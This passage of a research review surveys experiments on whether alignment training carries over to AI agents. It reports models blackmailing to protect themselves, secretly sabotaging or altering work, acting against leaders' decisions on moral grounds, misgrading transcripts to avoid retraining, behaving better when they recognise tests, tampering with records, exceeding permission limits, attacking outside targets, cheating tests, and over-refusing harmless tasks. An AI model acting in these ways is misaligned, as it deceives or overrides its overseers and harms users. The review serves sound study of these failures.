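Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of honeypots. The training carried over even though the model had advised on someone else's dilemma in training and faced its own as an agent in testing. This model also had the best overall score for misaligned behavior, ahead of both models trained on honeypots, on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of situations.

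The quality of the answers mattered a lot. Claude wrote a first response, then reread the conversation alongside the relevant part of its constitution (Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave) and rewrote the response to fit that part better. Without this rewrite, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time, almost as often as with no extra training. Leaving out an earlier step that improved the users' questions made little difference (2%).

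Sonnet 4 wrote these better answers itself, so it could already reason this way when given the constitution. Training seems to have made it reason this way by default. This fits Hase and colleagues' suggestion that a few easy examples can draw out knowledge a model already has.

The advice was also closer in subject to the test than its format suggests. To create the dilemmas, the researchers gave Claude a summary of the behavior that worried them, a model taking extreme action to advance its own interests, and asked for principles that applied to that behavior. The experiment shows that a lesson can carry over from advice in chat to action with tools, but not that advice on one subject protects against misbehavior on another.

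### Documents, stories and tools that nobody needs

If the model falls back on expectations from pretraining, changing those expectations should help. Kutasov and colleagues tested this by training models on text that looked like ordinary pretraining data, including blog posts, podcast transcripts and essays about the constitution, as well as stories about AIs that behave well. They then gave the models generic chat training. A large set of these documents, weighted towards stories, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

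This result isn't directly comparable with the 1% for the advice data, because it comes from a different test and a less fully trained starting model. Training on documents takes far more text than training on the advice data. The largest document sets had over 300 million tokens, and the blackmail rate was still falling as the researchers added more. OpenAI has reported a contrary result on training documents.

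Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misbehavior by a factor of 1.3 to 3, even though the stories were not about blackmail and many simply showed an AI handling a difficult conversation. The researchers wrote the stories to show good mental health, such as setting boundaries and staying calm under criticism, but they don't know whether that mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked as well.

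In these experiments, models that remembered the constitution better also blackmailed less, which suggests that they had learned to act on it as well as recite it. But they gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what they themselves think. This difference persisted in the later Claude Opus 4.5.

Kutasov and colleagues also tested whether the gains would last through further training. They applied reinforcement learning for harmlessness to four versions of a small model, three of which had been trained on the constitution documents. Those three kept their advantage throughout. This matters because developers do much of a model's training after this stage, but the test did not include training for coding or other skills, which might erode the gains more.

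In another experiment, the researchers kept the users' messages in their chat training the same but added tool descriptions and longer, more varied system prompts. The model never needed the tools, but its behavior in honeypots still improved slightly faster, and the difference was statistically significant. Because the researchers changed the tools and the system prompts together, we can't tell which helped. The result suggests that part of the original problem was superficial, in that the mere presence of tools had made the situation look unlike anything in safety training.

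### When a perfect score stops being informative

Anthropic trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on honeypots similar to its tests. According to the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), Anthropic's report on the model's safety and abilities, Sonnet 4.5 acted deceptively twice in about 52,000 test prompts.

A score like this may mean that the model became safer in general, or that it learned how to behave in this kind of scenario. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, training on honeypots lowered the honeypot score without reducing misbehavior on separate automated audits. They also report that in situations far from its training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which had not trained on honeypots. This failure is easy to miss because the training improves the test score but can leave much of the problem in place, and a better score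 gives people less reason to keep looking.

Anthropic reports that Sonnet 4.5 improved greatly over earlier models on every audit measure of harmful independent action. But a released model gets many kinds of training, so these gains may have come from something other than the honeypots. We can't tell from the near-perfect honeypot score how much of the improvement was general.

Sonnet 4.5 also often recognized that it was being tested. Anthropic had found in 2025 that Claude misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test than when it stated that the situation was real. To see how much this mattered for Sonnet 4.5, researchers looked for patterns in the model's activations linked to tests and fiction. They found one by subtracting its activations for a sentence about a real scenario from those for a sentence about a fictional one. They then suppressed each pattern and ran the tests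 again.

| Test | Runs in which the model said it might be a test | Misbehavior normally | Highest misbehavior with a pattern suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots similar to its training | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | A few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the first test, suppressing random patterns of the same strength caused no misbehavior, so the increase did not come just from disturbing the model. Most of the relevant patterns had smaller effects than the highest figure. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that later work raised Sonnet 4.5's rate on the original blackmail scenario from 0% to about 7%.

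Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the first set of honeypots and over 40% of the research sabotage runs. At worst, recognizing the test could therefore account for most of Sonnet 4.5's improvement on the honeypots closest to its training, but only a small part of its improvement on research sabotage. Anthropic found no sign that the model was trying to fool its testers. Noticing a test may just make it more likely to follow its principles. Either way, the model would look safer in tests than it is. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside tester, could not rule out that test recognition partly explained the model's low deception rates.

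Anthropic did not publish full honeypot results for Haiku 4.5 because that model also recognized the tests. The company says it did not trust the results to reflect behavior in real situations of this kind, in a passage of its system card quoted by the programmer Simon Willison.

For Opus 4.5, Anthropic replaced the honeypots with advice on users' dilemmas. The model scored 0% on the blackmail and related tests. Suppressing its awareness of tests increased blackmail only slightly and had no effect in the other two scenarios, so its good behavior seems to depend less on recognizing a test. Yet by the end of training it mentioned being tested about as often as Sonnet 4.5 did. Anthropic suggests in the model's system card that training it to think about the motives behind a request may have led it to consider testing as a possible motive. If so, teaching a model to reason carefully can make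 it both safer and harder to test. Anthropic no longer relies on these scenarios as its main evidence about this kind of misbehavior.

### Documents that settle what the examples mean

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) argue in *Model Spec Midtraining* that documents can help a model learn from examples in chat because the examples alone leave open which principle it should learn. The agents in CoinRun faced the same ambiguity when getting the coin and going right earned the same reward.

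One experiment demonstrated this by training two copies of a small Llama model on the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. Before that, one copy had been trained on documents that explained these preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that explained them by a liking for American things. The first copy then preferred affordable art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. Both copies were trained on the same examples of cheese preferences, so the documents must have determined what each copy learned from them.

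Their method, model spec midtraining, applies this idea to safety. A model spec, like Claude's constitution, describes how a model should behave. The researchers trained models on documents about a spec, then on single chat exchanges that followed it. They then tested the models as email agents that could avoid being replaced by doing harm. The table gives misbehavior rates for two open models with 32 billion parameters.

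| Training | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68% | 54% |
| Chat examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then chat examples | 5% | 7% |

Documents alone fell far short of this result. With enough chat examples, however, the advantage of adding documents can disappear. When the researchers used up to 80,000 examples with written reasoning, Qwen3 reached almost zero misbehavior without any documents. Documents may therefore be most useful when good examples are scarce. The spec also dealt specifically with fear of termination and with harmful ways of protecting one's goals, so the test covered familiar subjects in a new form.

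Li and colleagues also compared explaining rules with making them more detailed. They wrote three specs with the same five rules. One gave only the rules, another explained the values behind them, and the third broke them into many smaller rules. Explanations and smaller rules both reduced misbehavior, but explanations were better at preventing a model from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify harm. In Qwen2.5, the rate of such reinterpretation fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with smaller rules. Explanations seem to help a model apply a rule as its writers intended, but these results don't show that a developer has to choose between explanations and rules.

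A team at Google DeepMind adapted the approach to Gemini 3 Flash. In an informal research update, it reports that after the model had trained on such documents, chat training gave it the intended traits even in situations unlike those in the training. A result from another company's model is useful because Kutasov and colleagues warn that their own results may depend on Anthropic's models, tests and training methods.

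### What was left in summer 2026

Kutasov and colleagues also note that most of their experiments used small and mid-sized Claude models. Anthropic has since applied the methods to every model released from Opus 4.5 on and has seen improvements, but it has no systematic evidence of how the methods work at larger scales. The researchers don't expect the methods to stop a model from learning to reward hack in environments that encourage it. Their tests cover a finite set of scenarios, so a score of 0% can't rule out harmful actions in other scenarios.

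Lynch and colleagues looked for such actions by inventing workplaces for AI agents and revising the scenarios until something went wrong. They then ran each scenario 20 times per model. Because they used particular models when revising the scenarios, the failure rates are evidence that a failure recurs, but not of which model is safest.

In one scenario, an agent objects to an experiment that would remove a model's ability to report on itself, but must run it anyway. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. None of the five Claude models sabotaged it secretly, but all of them sometimes blocked or altered the work without permission and told the team they had done so. Opus 4.7 did this in 2 runs, Opus 4.5 in 8 and Opus 4.6 in 13.

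In another scenario, an agent is asked to help a company founder hide a $35,000 payment to himself. Opus 4.6 tampered with the records in 8 of 20 runs, Opus 4.8 in 1, Sonnet 4.6 in none and DeepSeek V4 in all 20. GPT-5.5 made the opposite mistake in some runs, sending the founder's private information to other people without permission instead of simply refusing to help.

Opus 4.5 also went too far for a good cause. As an assistant in a simulated version of Anthropic, it found evidence that the company had overstated a safety result. It told the company's leaders, who said they had considered the evidence and stood by the result. It later tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message. It then gave evidence to a nervous junior employee and helped her word a question for researchers at other companies.

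In the blackmail scenario, Claude 4 harmed someone to protect itself or its assigned goal. In several of the newer cases, Claude models instead overrode people because of a moral objection. Training a model to reason about ethics may not prevent this, and could encourage it if the model learns to reach moral conclusions more readily than it learns to leave decisions to others. Lynch and colleagues did not test this. Under Claude's constitution, a model with a moral objection should raise concerns or decline to continue, and avoid drastic action on its own.

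In the clearest experiment, Lynch and colleagues had models grade 18 transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. The graders were asked whether the model had followed the instruction, and the correct answer was always no. When told that a "no" would be used to train such refusals away, Opus 4.8 wrongly answered "yes" 74.4% of the time, compared with 3.3% when told that a "yes" would be used that way. When the first prompt also gave it an explicit option to decline, it still answered "yes" 16.7% of the time.

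Models from other companies made this mistake less often, in at most 14.4% of cases under the first prompt without the option to decline. But the transcripts involved mass surveillance and experiments meant to distress AI systems, subjects the researchers had chosen because Claude models tend to object to them. Other models might mislabel transcripts about other subjects.

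## Two OpenAI experiments on how far alignment training reaches

Anthropic improved Claude's behavior when using tools partly by training it on advice and documents that involved no tools. In 2026 OpenAI published two experiments on how broadly such training can affect a model's behavior. In one, a small amount of reinforcement learning on good conduct in conversations improved a model on dozens of other tests. In the other, training on documents about well-behaved AIs changed a model's answers to questions much like the documents but made little difference elsewhere.

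### Rewarding good conduct in 5% of training

For *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) had a language model write conversations that each combined one of 15 traits with one of 12 subjects. The traits included truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about possible harm. Each conversation came with criteria for a good answer. In one, a director wants the status lights on 620 robots to look brighter before a VIP visit in 50 minutes, which would mean updating the robots' firmware while most of them are working. The criteria reward a plan that updates only a few robots while they are on their chargers and includes a way to undo the change.

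The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train two models from the same starting point, with the same amount of compute. They trained one only on OpenAI's standard mix of tasks. For the other, they replaced 5% of that mix with the new conversations and rewarded answers that met the criteria.

They compared the models on 53 evaluations developed separately from the new conversations, covering deception, reward hacking, health advice and other subjects. The model with the new training did better on 44 of them and averaged a gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. Thirty of the gains and three of the losses were statistically significant.

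The rewards mattered more than the topics of the conversations. Rewarding the traits produced significant gains on seven of ten representative evaluations. When the researchers used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, the model did not improve significantly on any of the ten.

### Lessons about health and cheating in code

One of the 12 subjects was AI research, including alignment, so some of the training was close to what the evaluations measured. A stricter version avoided this overlap by using only health conversations for the 5%. The researchers tested this model on 19 evaluations unrelated to health. It beat the baseline on 17 of them, significantly on 14, and did significantly worse on one. The average gain was 11.3 points. In a blog post, Jagadeesh and colleagues say this result initially surprised them.

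One of the 19 evaluations uses impossible coding problems, such as ones with a time limit that no program can meet, so a model can pass the tests only by cheating. The health-trained model scored 40% for avoiding this kind of reward hacking, compared with 14% for the baseline. Health training had made the model more honest in coding, although it still did badly.

It is unclear how far this improvement extends. The model trained on all 12 subjects also improved greatly on one test with impossible coding tasks, but on another in the same paper it misbehaved about as often as the baseline (47% and 50%). The paper does not explain the difference.

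The health training may also have been closer to the coding test than it sounds. One of the 15 traits is pursuing a goal without quietly breaking the rules that make the task legitimate. If the health conversations used all 15 traits, the model had already practised not cheating, but in another subject. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept that their tests may share such features with the training. They hypothesize that many kinds of good behavior depend on a few general traits, so training on those traits should improve behavior in many areas.

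### Refusals and realistic conversations

Some of the improvement may have come from refusing more often. On the alignment evaluations, the model trained on all 12 subjects refused 23.9% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. Refusals in everyday chat also rose, from 1.5% to 2.7%.

To check this, the researchers looked only at cases where neither model refused. The trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by 11 points on average. Seven of the 20 evaluations measured traits the model had been trained on. On the other 13, the paper's figures give an average gain of about 6 points. There was almost no gain on the tests for scheming and for deception in written reasoning, so refusals may explain much of any improvement on those tests when all cases are counted.

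The model might also have learned to recognize tests. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used real conversations from OpenAI's products, which look less like tests. The trained model did better on 14 of these, but its average gain across the 16 was 3.6 points. Given the overall average, that implies a gain of about 11 points on the other 37, so the benefit in ordinary use may be smaller than the overall average suggests.

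These results are mostly evidence that good behavior carries over to different tasks, not harder ones. The subject, the format and the kind of misbehavior all changed, but the researchers did not sort the evaluations by difficulty or length. The best evidence about harder tasks comes from a test of deception with tools, since the new conversations did not specifically teach good conduct with tools. The model misbehaved in 68% of runs, down from 91%, so the training carried over only in part.

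### Why narrow training can spread

Earlier research had shown that bad behavior can spread this way. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of misbehavior starts to misbehave broadly. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may also begin to deceive people or give harmful advice. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) reports that the experts in a survey had failed to predict this.

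This is surprising because the model could have learned a narrower lesson. If all the training examples contain bad medical advice, the rules "give bad advice about medicine" and "give bad advice" both fit every example, just as "get the coin" and "go right" both fit every training level in CoinRun. Which rule the model learns then depends on its own bias.

Soligo and colleagues found that this bias favors the general rule. A model can learn the narrow rule if researchers add a penalty that discourages it from changing its answers on other subjects. The penalty can be based on KL divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. But the general rule fits the training examples better and is more stable when researchers disturb the model slightly. It also has more influence on how the model handles text like its pretraining data.

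One possible reason is that the model learned in pretraining what a generally harmful adviser sounds like, so it can fit the examples by adopting that character. To be harmful only about medicine, it would also have to learn to behave differently on other topics.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) tested whether changing the learning schedule could avoid this. It found no strong run that fitted the narrow examples equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere. A model's internal activity before fine-tuning also predicted how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards, which suggests that the spread of misalignment depends partly on what the model has already learned.

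The health experiment suggests that the same bias can help good behavior spread. However, Soligo and colleagues studied only harmful training, and good behavior may not be such a simple, unified trait. When Jagadeesh and colleagues compared 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment evaluations, the average correlation between two evaluations was only 0.11. This is higher than they would expect by chance, but a good score on one evaluation is still a weak predictor of a good score on another.

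Training on good traits might also limit emergent misalignment. The researchers took two models, one with trait training and one without, and fine-tuned both on bad medical advice. The model with trait training lost 8 points on a general test of misalignment, while the other lost 36. But the other model had received no reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning might have protected it just as well.

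### Documents about good and bad AIs

Instead of rewarding good conduct, developers can train a model on documents about how AIs behave or should behave, as Anthropic did. This is called alignment midtraining, and it usually comes after most of pretraining and before the model learns to act as an assistant.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested whether such documents affect behavior in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They trained several language models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, from scratch, varying only the text about AI. For two of the models, they added invented news articles, stories and other documents in which AIs behaved well or badly. These made up about 1% of the training text.

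The researchers then gave the models short scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any assistant training.

| Text about AI | Questions matched to the added documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
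| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones. The benefit extended to questions without matching documents and lasted through later training for chat. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of the original training kept most of the benefit.

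But choosing between two written options is much easier than doing a long task with tools, which these small models could not do. Tice and colleagues also did not use reinforcement learning, so they could not tell whether the effect would survive the training that modern reasoning models receive. In a separate test, the documents did not prevent emergent misalignment.

### The same documents after reasoning training

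In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, Korbak, Raymond and colleagues (2026) tried these documents on a larger model, similar in size to OpenAI's o4-mini. They trained one copy on about 230,000 documents (340 million tokens) about well-behaved AIs. A second copy received the same number of documents about badly behaved AIs, and a third received none. They then trained all three to reason, using fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on math, coding and similar tasks. They left out safety training so that it would not hide the documents' effect.

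As expected, of the three models, the one trained on good examples did best on Tice and colleagues' questions and the one trained on bad examples did worst. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the questions without matching documents.

The pattern largely disappeared in chat. The two models trained on documents scored about the same on five of seven evaluations. The model trained on good examples behaved better in a blackmail scenario, while the one trained on bad examples scored higher on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. Both did at least as well on all seven as the model trained without the documents. Korbak and colleagues suggest that either set of documents may have made alignment a more prominent subject for the model, regardless of how the AIs in them behaved.

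In agentic tasks, the average scores of the three models did not differ significantly. The model trained on good examples was the best at avoiding colluding with other agents and falsifying logs, but the worst on a task that involved checking a long document. On the chat and agentic evaluations, further reinforcement learning affected behavior more than the training documents did.

A developer who tested only with the multiple-choice questions would have missed this, because the documents appeared to work there. But the experiment does not show that difficulty caused the loss. The effect had already faded in chat, where the tasks differed from the questions but were not clearly harder. The agentic tasks added tools and more steps, but there was already little effect left for them to reduce.

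### Conduct rewarded late and documents read early

The difference between the training tasks and the tests probably does not explain why OpenAI's two experiments had such different results. Both included tests of blackmail, impossible coding tasks and compliance with the company's Model Spec, and neither trained directly on these tests.

The experiments differed more in their training. Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded the model for its own conduct, while Korbak and colleagues trained it on documents about what other AIs did. A model can learn to predict a story about an honest AI without becoming more honest itself. Jagadeesh and colleagues did not use such documents before the reward training, so its gains did not depend on them.

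Timing may also matter. The trait training ran alongside the standard reinforcement learning until the end, so no later stage could erode its effects before the tests. The document training came before a stage of reasoning training, which could have eroded its effects. Neither study ran the fairer comparison, which would put the trait training at the same early point and then apply the same reasoning training before testing.

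### Why documents lasted at Anthropic

Anthropic got more encouraging results from training on documents, though its experiments differed from OpenAI's in several ways. Kutasov and colleagues found that the documents greatly reduced blackmail, and that other benefits of the training lasted through reinforcement learning.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the documents | Various fictional AIs in risky situations | Claude's constitution, and stories about AIs that follow it |
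| Amount of text | About 340 million tokens | Over 300 million tokens in the largest sets |
| Reinforcement learning afterwards | Math, coding and similar tasks | Harmlessness |
| Main tests | Questions, chat and agentic tasks | Honeypots, questions about the constitution and automated audits |

The difference is more plausibly due to the content of the documents than to the amount of text, which was similar. Anthropic's documents described the character that the model was meant to have and explained the principles behind it. OpenAI's documents gave reasons for particular choices, but the AIs in them had different names and situations, which may have made the model less likely to apply the lessons to itself.

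The difference in later training may matter even more. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmlessness, which reinforced the documents' effect. OpenAI's rewarded correct answers to technical problems and included no safety training that could build on the documents. Anthropic therefore showed that the benefits can persist through training that supports them, while OpenAI's experiment came closer to testing whether they persist through training aimed at something else.

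The results also conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI's good examples had one of their clearest benefits in the blackmail scenario, which was one of Anthropic's main tests. If OpenAI had reported only that test, the two companies might have appeared to agree. But neither company has varied these factors one at a time, so we can't tell which matters most.

### How little it takes to override the documents

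Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined the effect of later training more closely in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter that shares out the work by fixed rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about AIs that follow the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter also meant choosing the cheapest crew.

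When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The documents had determined how the model interpreted the ambiguous examples, as in Li and colleagues' experiment with cheese. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples (2%) changed to favor the cheapest crew over the charter, and the model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

As in CoinRun, the 2% of examples that distinguished the two rules had a large effect, but here the model learned the wrong rule from them. If a developer's coding tasks occasionally reward cheating, those cases might likewise undo what the model learned from the documents.

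This failure would be hard to notice in chat, where the model that had switched to choosing the cheapest crews showed as much knowledge of the charter as the original model did and endorsed it about as often.

The documents' effect also depended on the kind of training that came after them. In a test with a different model, they raised charter-following by 34 percentage points when followed by fine-tuning on examples, but made a difference of only 8 points when followed by reinforcement learning without written reasoning. With written reasoning, the model often considered the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. This supports the idea that reinforcement learning weakened the effect of OpenAI's documents.

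Documents are most useful if they can teach behavior that the later examples do not cover. Baines and colleagues tested this by demonstrating only five of the charter's seven rules in fine-tuning. The documents raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. The improvement was smaller when the documents described these two rules without showing an AI following them. This smaller improvement is a problem for harder tasks, where developers may be unable to demonstrate the right behavior.

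These experiments mostly used one artificial task and a single training run per condition. Rules for assigning crews may also be easier to override than moral principles that recur throughout a model's training. Baines and colleagues expect the leading companies' methods to be more effective than the ones the team could reproduce.

### A released model on difficult tasks

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes later alignment improvements, ranging from the mix of pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning. In simulated office work designed to cause mistakes, GPT-6 Astra had unintended outcomes (such as unauthorized purchases) in 3.4% of cases, compared with 18.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The card does not show how much each change in training contributed.

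The UK AI Security Institute tested the model on something closer to a harder task, simulating difficult cybersecurity challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, the model attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs. In some runs it invented identities and tried to slip malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the model attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

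Clear permission limits therefore prevented most of the attacks, but the model did not reliably infer those limits on its own. The institute did not report results for an easier version of the challenges, so the test cannot show how much their difficulty contributed. The model also often considered that the environment might be simulated, and it may behave differently when it believes the targets are real.

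## Agents given more complex work

Some researchers have kept the safety rule the same while they lengthened an agent's task, added obstacles or gave the agent teammates.

### Choosing tools and taking more steps

In *How Brittle is Agent Safety?*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 375 harmful tasks and 60 harmless ones in a simulated environment with 53 general tools, such as web search and a command line. Each model did the tasks once choosing its own tools and once with the researchers supplying the right tool for each step, so that it only had to fill in the details. The table shows how often six of the models refused.

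| Model | Harmful tasks, model chooses tools | Harmful tasks, tools supplied | Harmless tasks, model chooses tools | Harmless tasks, tools supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78% | 91% | 8% | 18% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 76% | 95% | 10% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% | 78% | 2% | 5% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 74% | 94% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 27% | 70% | 2% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 57% | 63% | 3% | 0% |

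All eight models refused fewer harmful tasks when they had to choose tools than when they were given them. Ma and colleagues conclude that planning weakens a model's safety behavior. Overcaution may explain part of the difference for GPT-5 Mini, which also refused many more harmless tasks when given the tools, but it can't explain the result for Qwen3-235B-Thinking.

The supplied tools might also have made a task's purpose more obvious, but the models could recognize the harm without them. When the researchers asked the models beforehand whether the harmful tasks could do harm, their answers put the probability above 99%. The models often went ahead anyway, which fits Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's warning that answers about a described situation may not predict what an agent does in it.

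The tasks also came in three lengths, but refusals did not fall steadily as tasks got longer. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused more of the longest tasks than of the shortest. Ma and colleagues think that some agents failed at the planning and that these failures counted as refusals. A result from the harmless tasks weakly supports this: a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, "refused" 19% when it had to choose tools and 8% when it did not. Refusals of this kind would disappear as models got better at planning. But a longer task may also give a model more evidence of the user's intent, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

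Most of the models, if they refused at all, usually did so before starting a task. But about three-quarters of GPT-5's refusals came after it had begun work. It refused about as often as Qwen3-235B-Instruct but carried out fewer of the harmful steps, 14% on average compared with 24%. Stopping partway matters more in long tasks, where the first sign of danger may appear late.

A task can also get harder because something goes wrong. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, wrote 544 scenarios in which an agent had six tools, each able to do the whole job. Three had narrow permissions, such as reading a calendar, and three had broader ones, such as access to a whole workspace. The narrow tools sometimes returned temporary errors unrelated to permissions. GPT-5.2 used a broad tool straight away in 5 scenarios, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two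 in 35. A test in which every tool worked would have missed most of these failures.

### Learning to exceed an allowance

Training can make the problem much worse if breaking a limit helps an agent do more work. In one task in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, an agent completes jobs using its own computation and requests to an outside service. The instructions limit the number of requests, but nothing enforces the limit, and extra requests let the agent finish more jobs.

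The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, in two ways. One version received a reward only for the work it did. The other received

reward = work reward − λ × violation

where the violation is 1 if the agent broke a limit at any point and 0 otherwise, and λ is 1. The penalty makes obeying the limit the best strategy only if λ is larger than the extra reward from breaking it. In another of the paper's tasks, the best permitted strategy earns 0.87 and a known violation earns 0.91. Subtracting 1 reduces the reward for the violation to −0.09.

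| | Before training | Work reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeded a small allowance | 27% | 75% | 8% |
| Finished the task within a small allowance | 73% | 25% | 92% |
| Work done with a larger allowance (maximum 1) | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

A developer who measured only the amount of work would prefer the version trained on work reward alone. The work is genuine, so checking its quality would not reveal the violations either.

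The agent learned to break the limit even when only 25% of its training tasks offered a tempting violation. It learned more slowly at first than when all of them did, but after 128 training updates it was profiting from violations in 97.9% of restricted attempts. The other 75% of tasks gave it no reason to stop, because they came with larger allowances that permitted the same extra requests. Using every helpful request therefore earned the most reward in both kinds of task.

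The agent trained on work reward also exceeded its allowance on 12 new tasks of the same kind, in 21 of 24 attempts. The original model had never done so on these tasks. The researchers also tried this agent on an outside set of data-analysis problems and found two solutions in which it had used forbidden test answers. They did not estimate how often this happened.

### How far the learned limits carried over

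The agent trained with the penalty had learned more than how to stay within a fixed number of requests. On 24 new tasks with different allowances and wordings, it profited from a violation in 1 of 288 restricted attempts, compared with 10 for the original model and 135 for the agent trained on work reward alone. It also handled a new kind of rule, which gave each account a separate allowance. When the researchers raised the allowance, it used the extra requests in 94 of 96 attempts, so it was not overcautious.

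In a harder test, agents had to release a product while the rules changed. The owner might revise a validation rule after the product had passed, and the agent would then need a new report and a new approval before publishing. The agent trained with the penalty had never seen such tasks, but it finished them without a violation 89% of the time, compared with 67% for the original model. When permission to use an outside service also changed partway through, these rates fell to 56% and 42%. Every agent completed all the real work in both tests, so checking only the finished product would have missed violations in 44% of the trained agent's attempts at the second test.

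Transfer between very different tasks was weaker still. After training with the penalty on software repair, an agent broke spending limits in 39 of 62 attempts at a budgeting task, as often as the original model. An agent trained on repair without the penalty did so in 46. In this case, the penalty seems to have prevented training from making the agent worse, without making it safer than the original model.

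Adding the penalty late also helped less. An agent that had already learned to exceed its allowance still committed violations in 34 of 48 attempts after further training with the penalty, compared with 44 after further training without it. The paper tested only one small model, so larger ones may learn both the limits and the violations differently.

### From working alone to working in a team

Working with others can also make an agent's work more complex. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so no correct program could pass them all. Vaid instructed them not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Most experiments used the model GPT-5.6 Luna.

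When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of the code each teammate had submitted and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The problems and the rule had not changed, so a developer who tested each agent alone would have had little warning of how often agents would cheat in teams.

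Even when the record was still empty, 33% of the team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the lone agents given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who were not given it.

The cheating probably spread both because an accepted cheat suggested that the system tolerated cheating and because it showed a method that worked. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, so the apparent permission had some effect, but most agents still copied the cheat. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who then saw them in the record still cheated. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.

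Warnings worked best when they came early. When a teammate pointed out the faulty test and the rule before the check had labeled the cheat, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% when the same warning came after the check had accepted the cheat.

The habit of cheating partly carried over to new problems. On a second problem with an empty record, agents cheated 70% of the time if they had seen a cheat accepted and 32% of the time if they had not. This difference mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbors, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when these networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

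Results also varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This result may not hold for other Claude models or other settings, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

### Safety that lasts through later training

Developers usually keep training an agent after it behaves safely, to make it more useful. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) tested whether this later training undoes the safety training. The agents worked on 144 tasks with simulated tools, most of them legitimate requests that an agent could carry out dangerously. In one, a user asks to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug but does not say by how much. Before safety training, one model guessed 1,500 milligrams twice a day and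 updated the patient's record, but after safety training it asked what the dose should be.

Plaut trained four open models with DPO, first on pairs of runs that differed in safety and then on pairs that differed in helpfulness. Language models scored both qualities from 0 to 3 on tasks the agents had not trained on. The share of the safety gain that survived is

persistence = (Both − Helpful) / (Safe − Helpful)

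Each term is the safety score after a different kind of training. Both means training on safety and then helpfulness, Helpful means helpfulness only, and Safe means safety only. On average, 84% of the safety gain remained after the helpfulness training.

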